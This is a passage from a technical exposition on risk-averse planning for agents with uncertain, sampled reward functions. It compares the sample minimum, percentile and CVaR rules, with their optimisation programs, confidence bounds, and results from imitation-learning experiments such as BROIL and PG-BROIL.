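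### Choosing which samples to give up

An agent that has samples rather than a formula needs one yes-or-no variable per sample. Let z_i = 1 if the agent gives up on sample i, and 0 otherwise. To maximise x_k, it may give up k − 1 samples:

maximise y over μ, y and z, subject to
y ≤ Σ_{s,a} μ(s, a) · R_i(s, a) + M_i · z_i for i = 1, …, N
Σ_i z_i ≤ k − 1, with each z_i equal to 0 or 1

again with the balance equations for μ. The constant M_i is large enough that the constraint for sample i has no effect when z_i = 1. With k = 1 the agent can't give up any samples, and this is the linear program for the minimum. Otherwise it is a mixed-integer linear program. Solvers search over the values of z and use bounds to rule out most combinations without trying them.

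Meraklı and Küçükyavuz formulate a program of this type for a harder case, where both the costs and the transition probabilities are uncertain. Their program is non-linear because it multiplies the policy's action probabilities by its values in each scenario, but they can rewrite it exactly as a mixed-integer linear program if the policy must be deterministic. When only the rewards are uncertain, using occupancies avoids these products and lets the agent randomise.

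The agent can shrink the search by solving two ordinary planning problems for each sample, to find the highest and lowest returns that any policy can have under that reward. The k-th smallest of the highest returns is an upper limit on y, and the k-th smallest of the lowest returns is a lower limit. If no policy can reach the lower limit under some sample, the agent has to give up that sample. If every policy beats the upper limit under some sample, the agent can keep that sample without restricting y. The upper limit minus the lowest return under sample i is also a safe value for M_i.

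The search can still be large, since with 200 samples and ε = 5% there are about 10¹⁵ ways to choose the nine samples the agent gives up. But most of these choices don't help, because giving up a sample only helps if it was limiting y. Campi and Garatti (2010), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, note that if a problem always has exactly d support constraints, only C(r + d − 1, r) solutions violate exactly r of the sampled constraints. For a reward with three features, d is 4, and with r = 9 there are only 220 such solutions. So NP-hardness is mainly a concern when the reward has many features.

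A quick approximation is often available too. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz suggest choosing which samples to keep by looking at each one separately. In terms of returns, the agent keeps the N − k + 1 samples with the highest attainable return, then solves one linear program to find the policy with the best minimum return over them. The policy's percentile is at least as high as that minimum. For policies with non-linear parameters, *Solving Chance-Constrained Problems via a Smooth Sample-Based Nonlinear Approximation* (Peña-Ordieres, Luedtke and Wächter, 2019) replaces the empirical quantile with a differentiable function so that standard non-linear solvers can be used, though they may stop at a local optimum.

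### Which rank to report for a fixed policy

Suppose someone fixed the policy before drawing the samples, and let q be the true ε-quantile of its return. Each sampled return falls below q with probability ε, independently of the others, so the number that do has a binomial distribution. The j-th lowest return is above q exactly when fewer than j samples fall below q:

P( x_j > q ) = Σ_{i=0}^{j−1} C(N, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(N−i)

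This is also the probability that more than a fraction ε of the posterior lies below x_j. For j = 1, it reduces to (1 − ε)^N, the probability for the sample minimum.

With N = 1,000 and ε = 5%, the plain percentile is x₅₀, and the formula gives a 48% chance that it overshoots the true quantile. If the agent uses x₅₁ instead, the chance is 54%. Overshooting roughly half the time is normal for a reasonable estimate, but it makes for a weak guarantee. Someone who reads "at least y under 95% of plausible rewards" probably doesn't expect the statement to be false in half of all cases, even if it is usually only slightly false.

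To make the statement with confidence 1 − δ, the agent reports a lower-ranked return, using the largest j for which the sum is at most δ. For ε = δ = 5%, that is the lowest of 59 samples, as before, or the second lowest of 93. With 1,000 samples, the number below q averages 50 with a standard deviation of 6.9, and the agent can report the 39th lowest. The chance of failure is then just over 4%, compared with about 6% for the 40th lowest.

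Requiring this confidence therefore moves the reported return down 11 ranks out of 1,000. As N grows, the shift becomes a smaller share of the list, because the standard deviation of the count grows only with the square root of N. The reported return is 1.7% of the way up from the bottom of the list for 59 samples, 3.9% for 1,000 and 4.6% for 10,000.

### Optimising the policy on the same samples

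Like the minimum, the 39th lowest return is not safe to report if the agent used the same 1,000 samples to choose the policy. The agent also chose which samples to ignore, so luck can inflate the return in a second way.

Campi and Garatti's sampling-and-discarding theorem covers both. The agent draws N samples, discards r of them by any rule it likes, and optimises over the rest. The chosen policy must earn less than y under every discarded sample; otherwise that sample goes back on the list. If d is the number of decision variables and V is the probability that a fresh reward gives a return below y, then for a convex problem

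P( V > ε ) ≤ C(r + d − 1, r) · Σ_{i=0}^{r+d−1} C(N, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(N−i)

The proof builds on the theorem for the minimum. For any r samples chosen in advance, let v be the violation probability of the solution computed from the other N − r. This solution violates all r chosen samples with probability v^r. The earlier theorem limits how likely large values of v are, so Campi and Garatti can bound the chance that the solution violates all r samples and v exceeds ε. The agent might discard any of the C(N, r) sets of r samples, so they sum this bound over all the sets, and the total simplifies to the right-hand side. With d = 1, the leading factor is 1 and the bound matches the one for a fixed policy, with j = r + 1.

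The table gives the return an agent can report for ε = 5%. The last two columns allow a 5% chance of failure. The last column also assumes a reward with three features, so d = 4.

| Samples | Plain percentile | Policy fixed in advance | Policy optimised on the same samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 3rd lowest | Lowest | No guarantee |
| 93 | 5th lowest | 2nd lowest | No guarantee |
| 1,000 | 50th lowest | 39th lowest | 22nd lowest |
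| 10,000 | 500th lowest | 464th lowest | 377th lowest |

With 1,000 samples, the optimising agent can discard only 21, less than half the number the plain percentile allows. Some of this loss may come from the proof, which counts some possibilities more than once when it adds up probabilities over sets. But Campi and Garatti show that no bound valid for every convex problem and every discarding rule can be smaller than the sum without its leading factor. Even the best such bound would therefore let the agent discard at most 35 samples. As N grows, the fraction of samples the agent can discard approaches ε.

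Discarding samples can improve the solution considerably. In one example, Campi and Garatti fit a cubic curve to 2,000 data points and find the narrowest strip around it that contains them all. The strip is 6.08 wide, and they can guarantee that at most 1.7% of new points fall outside it. Discarding ten points cuts the width to 4.32 and raises the guaranteed limit to 3.1%. With 90 discarded, the width is 2.06 and the limit 9.7%. An agent can explore a similar trade-off for its rewards before choosing r, as long as it adds up the failure chances for all the values it considers. Campi and Garatti used a failure chance of 10⁻¹⁰ for each value, so the total for ten values is only 10⁻⁹.

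### When the problem is not convex

Luedtke and Ahmed (2007), in *A Sample Approximation Approach for Optimization with Probabilistic Constraints*, analyse the same idea without requiring convexity. They let the sampled problem have its own tail level ε′, which can be stricter than the ε the designer cares about. For a set of M candidate policies, their argument shows that every policy's sampled percentile at level ε′ is at or below its true ε-quantile, except with probability at most

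M · exp( −2N(ε − ε′)² )

This applies to deterministic policies and any policy a heuristic finds among the M candidates. Campi and Garatti's theorem also allows any discarding rule, but it requires the agent to solve the remaining problem exactly.

For the 4⁶⁴ deterministic policies of the 64-cell gridworld, with ε = 5%, ε′ = 2.5% and a 5% chance of failure, the formula requires about 73,000 samples. The formula is crude when ε is small, and a sharper binomial bound reduces this to about 11,500. The sample minimum, with ε′ = 0, requires about 1,800. Luedtke and Ahmed consider such advance estimates very conservative. They recommend solving a problem of manageable size, perhaps at a stricter tail level, and then checking the candidate on one very large fresh sample.

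The agent can maximise the plain percentile on one list of rewards by any method, then draw 1,000 new rewards and report the policy's 39th-lowest return on the new list. As with the certificate on held-back samples, the policy is fixed before it is tested on the new rewards. Evaluating one policy on the new list takes little computation compared with optimising over that list.

Luedtke and Ahmed also show how to bound how much better the agent could have done. At ε′ = ε, the policy with the best true ε-quantile has a sampled score that equals or exceeds that quantile at least about half the time, and the best sampled score over all policies is at least as high. Solving the sampled problem on ten independent lists gives ten optimal scores. The highest is an upper limit on the best true quantile with about 99.9% confidence, since the probability that all ten fall short is only about (1/2)¹⁰.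 If the chosen policy's certified level is close to this limit, further search isn't worthwhile. Solving for the sample minimum instead would require 15,157 lists for the same confidence at ε = 5%, even with only 150 samples in each.

Campi and Garatti show that, with enough samples and the best choice of which to discard, the resulting y is, with high probability, at least as high as the best quantile any policy attains at a slightly stricter tail level. They concede that finding the best choice can be impractical. *Uncertainty Partitioning with Probabilistic Feasibility and Performance Guarantees for Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) still lists the lack of explicit performance bounds as a gap in sampling and discarding.

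### Brown and Niekum's bound on policy loss

Brown and Niekum apply the fixed-policy calculation to robots that learn from demonstrations. They measure a policy by its loss under each sampled reward, meaning the best return attainable under that reward minus the policy's own. This subtraction removes the reward's arbitrary zero point. They fix the scale by requiring the absolute values of the feature weights to sum to 1. Since a high loss is bad, the ranks start at the highest loss and go down.

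The robot samples rewards from the posterior, computes the policy's loss under each, sorts the losses and reports one of the highest. In the grid experiments, the Markov chain ran for 10,000 steps. Dropping the first 100 and keeping every twentieth leaves 495 samples. For ε = 5%, the plain percentile would be the 25th-highest loss. The paper's formula for 95% confidence uses a normal approximation to the binomial distribution and selects the 18th-highest. The exact calculation selects the 17th-highest. The results differ because the paper's sum contains one term too many, a minor error that lowers the confidence to just under 94%.

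Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random gridworlds of 81 cells. Each cell had one of eight terrain types of unknown value, and moves went sideways 30% of the time. For the main comparison with earlier theory, an existing algorithm learned a policy from the demonstrations. Brown and Niekum then compared their bound on the policy's loss with one that Syed and Schapire had derived from a concentration inequality. All the bounds in the table have 95% confidence.

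| Bound on policy loss | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Share of trials in which it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile, ε = 5% | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| Percentile, ε = 1% | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

The older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. This comparison somewhat overstates the percentile's advantage. With a discount factor of 0.9 and weights that sum to 1 in absolute value, no policy can lose more than 10, so the older bound is uninformative for nine or fewer demonstrations. It also uses no prior. It is more impressive that the percentile bound was both small and nearly always correct. However, the conditions were favourable, because the demonstrator was optimal and the experimenters drew the true weights at random from the kind of space that the robot's prior covered.

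Brown and Niekum also compared the percentile bound with a tighter worst-case bound. This worst-case bound is the largest difference between the demonstrator's and the policy's discounted feature counts, which is the loss under the most unfavourable reward weights. The percentile bound was often four times smaller. With nine demonstrations, the percentile bound also held in more than 95% of trials for policies that took a wrong action in over three-quarters of the cells.

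A driving simulation shows why such a worst case can mislead. The robot saw one 100-step demonstration, in which a car changed lanes at random and avoided collisions, and then ranked three existing policies. The first avoided other cars but preferred the right lane, the second stayed on the road but ignored other cars, and the third tried to hit them. They averaged 0, 13.65 and 42.75 collisions. The percentile bounds of 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44 ranked them correctly, but the worst-case bounds of 5.51, 1.93 and 4.11 put the safe policy last. Its preference for the right lane made its lane counts differ greatly from the demonstrator's, and the worst-case bound put all the reward weight on that difference. But a reward that depends only on lanes poorly explains a driver who changes lanes at random and never hits anyone.

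This is good evidence for using the posterior, but weaker evidence for preferring a percentile to the sample minimum, because the experiment's worst case was taken over all possible weights, including ones the demonstration made very improbable. The highest loss among the sampled rewards might also have ranked the three drivers correctly.

The bound is designed to evaluate a policy, not optimise one, but Brown and Niekum also used it to improve a policy in a small demonstration on a grid of white and red cells. They started from the policy that was best under the most likely reward and repeatedly changed the action in whichever single cell reduced the 1% bound most, until no change helped. The resulting policy avoided the red cells, whereas the original had treated them as only marginally worse than white ones. After a search like this, a claim of 95% confidence for the final policy requires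 fresh reward samples.

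## The case for sample CVaR

In the twenty-sample example, lowering policy B's lowest return from 0 to −1,000 leaves its percentile at 9 but reduces its CVaR from 4.5 to −495.5. The main advantage of CVaR over the percentile is that it includes the size of the losses in the tail, so an agent that maximises it gains nothing by concentrating its losses in the few rewards below the cut-off. Its main advantage over the minimum is that, like the percentile, it estimates a quantity that stays fixed as the agent samples more rewards. Sample CVaR is also nearly as easy to optimise as the minimum, because it is a concave function of the policy's occupancies.

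### From a tail average to a linear program

CVaR looks awkward to optimise, because a change of policy also changes which rewards are in its tail. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, solved this problem in 2000 for investment portfolios. Their formula replaces the tail with a trial threshold σ. If the return X is below σ, the shortfall is σ − X, and otherwise it is zero. For returns, the formula uses the function

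F(σ) = σ − (1/ε) · E[ max(0, σ − X) ]

Suppose we raise σ by a small amount h. The first term grows by h, and so does the shortfall under every reward whose return is already below σ. If those rewards make up a fraction p of the posterior, F changes by h(1 − p/ε). F therefore rises as long as p is less than ε and falls once p is greater, so it peaks at the ε-quantile q. For a continuous distribution, a fraction ε of rewards have a shortfall at that point, and their average shortfall is q minus their average return. This gives

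F(q) = q − (1/ε) · ε · ( q − E[X | X ≤ q] ) = E[X | X ≤ q]

which is CVaR. With N samples, F is made of straight segments that meet at the sampled returns, and its slope between x_j and x_{j+1} is 1 − j/(εN). The peak is at x_k, with k equal to εN rounded up, and its height is the tail average with the fractional weight described earlier. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002), by the same two authors, extends the theory to distributions of this kind, which come from finite sampling.

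In the example with 20 samples and ε = 10%, εN is 2, so F(σ) is σ minus half the total shortfall. Let the third-lowest returns again be 12 for A, 9 for B and 8 for C, with all the others at least 9.

| Policy | Three lowest returns | F(3) | F(4) | F(7) | F(9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 12 | 3 | **4** | **4** | **4** |
| B | 0, 9, 9 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 | **4.5** |
| C | 3, 7, 8 | 3 | 3.5 | **5** | 4.5 |

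The highest values are 4, 4.5 and 5, the same as the CVaRs calculated directly. For A, F is flat between the second-lowest and third-lowest returns because εN is a whole number. The percentiles under the two conventions are opposite ends of this flat stretch, so the choice of convention can change how policies rank by percentile but not by CVaR.

To optimise the policy, the agent maximises over σ and the occupancies together. It needs one extra variable z_i for the shortfall under each sample:

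maximise σ − (1/εN) · Σ_i z_i over μ, σ and z, subject to
z_i ≥ σ − Σ_{s,a} μ(s, a) · R_i(s, a) and z_i ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, N

together with the balance equations for μ. Since a larger z_i lowers the objective, the solver makes each one as small as the constraints allow, which is exactly the shortfall. The percentile program also has one z_i per sample, but there each is a yes-or-no decision to give up on a sample. Here z_i is an amount, so the program stays linear. A 64-cell gridworld with 4 actions and 2,000 samples needs 2,257 variables, none of which has to be an integer. The version in the appendix of Brown and colleagues has a plus sign before the shortfall term where there should be a minus. As printed, a solver could improve the objective without limit by raising the z_i.

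Concavity means that a random mixture of two policies has a CVaR at least as high as the average of their separate CVaRs, weighted by the mixing probabilities. In the earlier example, a coin toss between two policies lowered the percentile from 5 to −2.5. At ε = 10%, both policies and the mixture have a CVaR of −2.5.

This convenience depends on knowing the transition probabilities. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that know the reward function but not the transition probabilities, and note that maximising CVaR is then NP-hard. A policy visits states with different frequencies under each sampled transition model, so no single set of occupancies gives its return under all of them.

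### CVaR as a worst case over reweighted samples

Lobo and colleagues also use a second description of CVaR. Suppose an adversary may change the probabilities of the N samples, but may not give any of them more than 1/ε times its original probability of 1/N. To make a policy's expected return as low as possible, the adversary puts the maximum weight on its worst samples until the weights add up to 1. The result is sample CVaR:

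CVaR = min over weights ξ of Σ ξ_i · x_i, where 0 ≤ ξ_i ≤ 1/(εN) and Σ ξ_i = 1

Without a cap on the weights, the adversary can put all the weight on one sample, and CVaR becomes the sample minimum. As with the minimum, a policy that maximises CVaR is optimal for some weighted average of the sampled reward functions. But with 2,000 samples and ε = 5%, no weight can exceed 1/100, so at least 100 samples contribute to that average, whereas the minimum may depend on only three or four.

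### A CVaR level is also a percentile level

Every return in the tail is at or below the ε-quantile, so their average can't be above it. If a policy's CVaR over the posterior is at least y, then

P( return ≥ y ) ≥ 1 − ε

which is Delage and Mannor's chance constraint. Rockafellar and Uryasev make the same point about losses: a portfolio with a low CVaR necessarily has a low value at risk, the financial name for the quantile. On a finite list, a sample CVaR of at least y means that fewer than εN samples give a return below y.

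The converse fails, for example when B's lowest return is −1,000. An agent can use the linear program as a cautious substitute for the much harder percentile problem, because the CVaR it reaches is a lower bound on the best attainable percentile. The chosen policy's own percentile is usually higher than its CVaR. In the table, the agent picks C, which has a CVaR of 5 and a percentile of 7. It gives up B's percentile of 9 for a better worst case.

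For Gaussian rewards, the 5% quantile is 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, and CVaR at 5% is 2.063 below. At ε = 12.5%, CVaR is also about 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, so an agent that maximises it picks the same policy as one that maximises the 5% quantile. With Gaussian rewards, choosing between the two rules therefore amounts to choosing a tail level. The rules differ in more than tail level only when some policies have a heavier or more skewed lower tail than others.

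### Coherence

In 1999, Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have, and called measures with all four coherent. For a score of returns, the properties are:

- **Monotonicity.** If one policy's return is at least as high as another's under every reward, its score is at least as high.
- **Translation.** Adding a constant to all of a policy's returns adds the same constant to its score.
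- **Scaling.** Doubling all the returns doubles the score.
- **Superadditivity.** The score of a sum of returns is at least the sum of the separate scores. (For losses the inequality is reversed, and the usual name is subadditivity.)

CVaR has all four properties. The percentile has the first three but can violate the last. Suppose an agent has two separate tasks and 20 sampled reward functions. The first task earns −10 under sample 1 and 5 under the rest, and the second earns −10 under sample 2 and 5 under the rest. At ε = 10%, the percentile is 5 for each task but −5 for the total, because the total return is −5 under both of the first two samples. The CVaR is −2.5 for each task and −5 for the total. A designer who certifies the parts of a system separately can safely add up their CVaRs but not their percentiles.

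The coherence argument is weaker if the agent always scores its whole return at once, because it then never adds scores together. Coherence also doesn't favour CVaR over the minimum, which is coherent too.

### CVaR in imitation learning

Brown and colleagues apply the linear program to sampled rewards in Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning, or BROIL. Its objective is

λ · (mean return over the samples) + (1 − λ) · CVaR

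with λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the agent maximises CVaR alone, and at λ = 1 it ignores risk. The blend addresses a weakness of pure CVaR, which takes no account of returns outside the tail. Lobo and colleagues make the same complaint about the percentile: it ignores average performance even when several policies are tied for best. An agent that thinks only about improbable events can also become absurdly timid, and Brown and colleagues mention a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. The mean return is linear in the occupancies, so the blended problem is still a linear program.

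In Brown and colleagues' first experiment, a machine passes through four states as it ages, and in each one the agent either replaces parts or does nothing. The replacement cost has a normal distribution. The cost of doing nothing has a gamma distribution, with a low average but a long tail of high costs that grows as the machine ages. There are no demonstrations, so they drew 2,000 reward functions from this prior. They set ε = 1%, which leaves 20 samples in the tail.

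At λ = 1, the agent never replaced parts, because doing nothing has a higher expected return. At λ = 0, it always replaced parts in the fourth state and chose at random whether to replace them in the second and third. Intermediate values of λ improved CVaR greatly and reduced expected return only a little. Randomising is a sensible hedge in this model, but Lobo and colleagues warn that it may be unethical in medicine and makes a policy harder to evaluate once deployed. If the policy has to be deterministic, the program needs integer variables and loses much of its speed advantage.

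The second experiment uses the grid of red and white cells in which the demonstrator never enters red. Brown and colleagues set ε = 5%, so 100 of the 2,000 posterior samples were in the tail, and tried two versions of BROIL. With plain returns and λ = 0, the agent took a shortcut through a red cell on the far right, because some of the sampled rewards also penalized white cells and made a long detour risky. When they subtracted the demonstrator's return under each reward, the agent avoided red entirely at λ = 0 and became more willing to cross it as λ rose. The choice of reference point can therefore change a CVaR policy, as it can a worst-case policy.

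"Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning" compares BROIL with two older methods. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MaxEnt) matches the demonstrator's average feature counts while keeping behaviour as random as possible. Its policy sometimes crossed red cells and sometimes moved away from the exit. Linear programming apprenticeship learning (LPAL) maximises the agent's margin over the demonstrator under the worst reward weights. It avoided red cells, but trying to reproduce the demonstrator's feature counts exactly made its behaviour so random that it didn't always reach the exit quickly. The version of BROIL that subtracts the demonstrator's return had a better mean and CVaR than both.

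This comparison doesn't test CVaR against the sample minimum, because LPAL, although a worst-case method, doesn't use the 2,000 samples. Like the worst-case bound in Brown and Niekum's driving simulation, it covers every possible set of reward weights, however badly they fit the demonstration, which is why LPAL copies the feature counts so closely. A test of the rule alone would maximise the minimum, the percentile and CVaR over the same samples. The comparison also favours BROIL because it scores the policies on the two quantities that BROIL maximises.

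One reviewer of the paper by Brown and colleagues accepted the need for adjustable caution but wasn't convinced that CVaR was the best way to provide it. Several reviewers wanted larger experiments. The method does scale to larger grids. Solving the program for a grid of 3,600 cells took about two minutes on a laptop, not counting the time to sample the rewards.

### Larger problems and policy gradients

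The linear program requires a list of all states and known transition probabilities. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, do without both. Their method, PG-BROIL, improves a policy such as a neural network in small steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy and records the trajectories.
2. It scores every trajectory under all N sampled rewards, and averages the scores to estimate the policy's N returns.
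3. It tries each of these returns as the threshold σ and keeps the one that maximises the CVaR formula.
4. It adjusts the policy to raise a weighted sum of the returns. Samples with returns at or below σ get a weight proportional to λ + (1 − λ)/ε, and the others get a weight proportional to λ.

Scoring the same trajectories under many rewards takes more computation but no additional experience in the environment, which is often the more expensive resource.

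In one experiment, a simulated robot could reach its goal faster by crossing a grey region of uncertain value. Crossing had an average reward of 5 per step, but a 5% chance of a reward of −500. The robot went straight through at high λ and took a longer route around almost all of the region at low λ. At λ = 0, however, the policy had a lower mean and a lower CVaR than the one at λ = 0.2. Optimisation can become unstable when λ is near zero, which Javed and colleagues think is likely because a sample's weight changes abruptly as its return crosses σ. So the linear program's guarantee of a global optimum doesn't carry over to this method.

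The more informative experiments start from human preferences between pairs of demonstrations. In TrashBot, a robot should collect trash and stay out of a grey border. In Reacher, a robot arm should touch a target without entering a region that never appeared in the demonstrations. Javed and colleagues used Bayesian REX to infer a posterior over reward functions, then compared PG-BROIL with a policy trained on the posterior's mean reward.

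| Task | Average per episode | PG-BROIL | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrashBot, ε = 5%, λ = 0.8 | Pieces of trash collected | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| TrashBot, ε = 5%, λ = 0.8 | Steps in the grey border | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Reacher, ε = 10%, λ = 0.15 | Steps at the target | 102.0 | 94.5 |
| Reacher, ε = 10%, λ = 0.15 | Steps in the unknown region | 1.7 | 13.5 |

In a third task, the video game Boxing, PG-BROIL averaged 23.9 points with ε = 10% and λ = 0.3, while no other method averaged more than 1.7. The mean reward gave heavy weight to landing punches and did not penalise being hit. Some of the sampled rewards did penalise it, so the risk-averse agent also learned to defend itself.

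These comparisons are better than the LPAL comparison because the methods compared use the same posterior. They show that extra weight on the tail can help a great deal. But Javed and colleagues report the best value of λ for TrashBot and Boxing, which favours their method, and the Reacher and Boxing results come from only three training runs. None of the reported policies maximises CVaR alone. The tail receives 24% of the total weight in TrashBot, where λ = 0.8 and ε = 5%, and 87% in Reacher. The experiments also don't test the minimum or the percentile, which might have avoided the same mistakes.

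### How accurate sample CVaR is for a fixed policy

Sample CVaR is only an estimate of the posterior's CVaR, and even for a fixed policy it is slightly too high on average. The first bound on the error came from David B. Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*. Suppose the policy's return has a continuous distribution over a known range of width U. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

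true CVaR ≥ sample CVaR − U · √( 5 ln(3/δ) / (εN) )

With N = 2,000 and ε = δ = 5%, the margin is 0.45U, nearly half the range. The margin depends on εN, the number of samples in the tail, so reducing the margin to 0.1U takes about 41,000 samples at ε = 5% and about 205,000 at ε = 1%.

This bound covers the dangerous error, in which the sample makes the policy look safer than it is. For the opposite error, David Brown's margin grows as 1/ε instead of 1/√ε. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson, 2020) credits Wang and Gao with improving this to 1/√ε in 2010, though Wang and Gao's result still requires both ends of the range to be known.

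Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, need only one end of the range. Let a be the lowest possible return, and let

w = √( ln(1/δ) / (2N) )

Except with probability δ, the true share of rewards below any given return exceeds the share in the sample by at most w, for all returns at once. The worst distribution consistent with this has probability w at a, and otherwise follows the samples from the lowest upwards. Its CVaR is therefore a lower limit on the true one:

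true CVaR ≥ [ w · a + (ε − w) · (average of the lowest fraction ε − w of samples) ] / ε

If *w* is larger than ε, the limit is *a*. The margin grows as 1/ε, which is worse than David Brown's, but the formula doesn't depend on the highest possible return. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrects a passage in the original paper that named the wrong end of the range.

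With 2,000 samples and ε = δ = 5%, w is 2.7%, so more than half of the tail in this formula is the worst possible return. For returns between 0 and 1, if every sample in the tail is 0.5, the newer bound guarantees a CVaR of 0.23 and the older one only 0.05. If every sample in the tail is 0.9, the newer bound guarantees 0.41 and the older one 0.45. Thomas and Learned-Miller found the newer bound, which is theirs, significantly tighter in most of their numerical comparisons.

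At ε = 1%, the level in the maintenance experiment, neither bound is useful with 2,000 samples, because David Brown's margin is wider than the whole range and w is larger than ε. Neither bound applies to that experiment anyway, because a gamma distribution puts no upper limit on costs.

A guarantee for sample CVaR needs some assumption about extreme returns. A reward function with a one-in-a-million probability would almost never appear among 2,000 samples, yet it could lower the true CVaR by any amount if its return were low enough. The guarantees for the minimum and the percentile need no such assumption, because they only limit how often a return falls below some level.

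Many agents have a known limit on returns. Brown and colleagues scale every sampled weight vector to length 1, since rescaling a reward doesn't change which policy is optimal for it. A policy's return then lies between −‖Φ(π)‖ and ‖Φ(π)‖, where Φ(π) is its vector of expected discounted feature counts. This range can be much narrower than the range over all policies. When returns have no limit, *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) bounds the error of sample CVaR if the tail is light, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls exponentially. For heavier tails, it uses a modified estimate that truncates extreme values.

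All of these bounds assume that someone fixed the policy before drawing the samples. Mhammedi and colleagues prove one that still holds when the same samples guide the choice. For losses between 0 and 1, the main error term is of order

√( Ĉ · K / (εN) )

where Ĉ is the sample CVaR of the loss. K measures how far the agent's final probabilities over policies have moved from probabilities it fixed in advance. A very specific choice among many policies makes K large. The simpler option, as with the other two rules, is to evaluate the chosen policy on a fresh list of rewards.

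### How much the extremes should count

The grey region in the experiment by Javed and colleagues shows how CVaR and the percentile differ. Its value per step was −500 with probability 5%, −40 with probability 5%, and zero or more otherwise. At ε = 10%, the percentile of this value is −40 and its CVaR is −270. If the −500 became −5,000, the percentile would still be −40, but CVaR would fall to −2,520. Someone who believes the −5,000 could object that the percentile ignores a catastrophe, while someone who suspects that the number is an accident of how the prior was written could object that it determines the policy under CVaR.

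Optimisation makes the first concern more serious. A policy chosen for other reasons may have a disaster just beyond the cut-off by coincidence, but an agent that maximises a percentile will seek out such policies whenever they improve the rest of the distribution. *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* (2018) opens with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The paper finds that, for a broad class of problems, optimising the quantile gives solutions that are not robust to small errors in the model, whereas optimising convex measures such as CVaR generally gives robust ones.

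The second concern, raised by statisticians, is robustness, or how little an estimate of risk changes when the data change slightly. In *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010) found a conflict between subadditivity and robustness, and concluded that CVaR is less robust than the empirical quantile. With 2,000 samples and ε = 5%, lowering one return in the tail by 10,000 lowers sample CVaR by 100, while the percentile moves by at most one rank, however extreme the change. By this standard the minimum is the least robust of the three, since the same change to the lowest return lowers it by the full 10,000.

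*Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* studies the policy that comes out of an optimisation, while Cont and colleagues study the estimate for a given policy, so the two don't contradict each other. *Trade-Off Between Robust Risk Measurement and Market Principals* (2011) responds to Cont and colleagues more directly, showing that risk measures that are robust in their sense always produce pathological financial positions, which it calls "Good Deals". For a reward-uncertain agent, the comparable danger is a policy that does very well under 96% of rewards because it accepts ruin under the other 4%. Insensitivity to one bad sample is useful if the sample is an error, but it makes such a policy attractive if the sample is right.

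The scale of the sampled rewards is another difficulty, because multiplying one of them by 100 can make that sample dominate the tail average. Scaling all weight vectors to length 1 prevents this, but it also treats low-stakes and high-stakes reward functions as equal, and a cautious agent may need to account for that difference. A percentile is less sensitive to scale, although rescaling can still move a sample across the cut-off.

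A percentile claim is also simpler to check, since one can draw new rewards and count how many give a return below y. Checking a CVaR claim requires estimating how low those returns are, which takes many more samples if a few extreme values dominate. Wang's *Robustness issues on risk measures* lists this among the arguments in the equivalent debate over bank and insurance regulation. Regulators haven't settled on one measure. Solvency II, which covers European insurers, uses the quantile, the Swiss Solvency Test uses CVaR, and Basel IV, which covers banks, uses both.

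For an agent with sampled rewards, the choice between CVaR and a percentile depends largely on where the low returns come from. If an engineer has estimated what a broken machine would cost, the size of the loss is informative, and CVaR correctly takes it into account. If the low returns reflect only the shape of a prior over terrain that no demonstration visited, their size is much less informative. But a percentile doesn't fix this problem. It lets the agent cross the unknown terrain whenever fewer than a fraction ε of the samples give a low return for crossing, even though those samples may be the agent's only evidence of danger.

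## What happens to each rule as more rewards are sampled

Sampling more rewards from the posterior adds no evidence about the true reward, because the demonstrations stay the same. But it makes the worst-case rule more cautious, while the percentile converges to a fixed value, as does CVaR unless the tail is extremely heavy.

### Adding one sample

When the agent adds a reward to its list, a policy's new minimum is the lower of its old minimum and its return under the new reward, so it can't rise. Since this holds for every policy, the best minimum that any policy can attain can't rise either. Assif P. K., Chatterjee and Banavar (2019), in *Scenario approach for minmax optimization with emphasis on the nonconvex case*, make the same observation about costs, and add that the sampled value never exceeds the true worst-case cost.

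The percentile and CVaR can rise or fall when a sample is added. In the twenty-sample example, policy C's three lowest returns were 3, 7 and 8, and the tail level was 10%. If C earns 50 under a 21st sample, its minimum stays at 3, but its percentile rises from 7 to 8 and its CVaR from 5 to 5.14, because the tail now holds 2.1 samples instead of 2. If C earns 1 under the 21st sample, its minimum falls to 1 and its CVaR to 2.24, while its percentile stays at 7.

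A policy's minimum return falls only rarely as more rewards are sampled, which can make it look more stable than it is. The lowest of 2N returns is equally likely to be in the first or second half of the sample, so an engineer who doubles the sample to check whether the minimum has settled will see no change half the time. Over 10,000 samples, the minimum reaches a new low only about ten times on average, counting the first sample.

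### The number of samples as a tail level

For a fixed policy, the expected share of rewards below the minimum of N samples is 1/(N + 1), so N sets the tail level. Suppose two designers have the same posterior and both tell their agents to plan for the worst sampled reward. If one draws 20 samples and the other 2,000, the first agent guards against roughly the worst 4.8% of rewards and the second against the worst 0.05%, although neither designer chose those levels deliberately.

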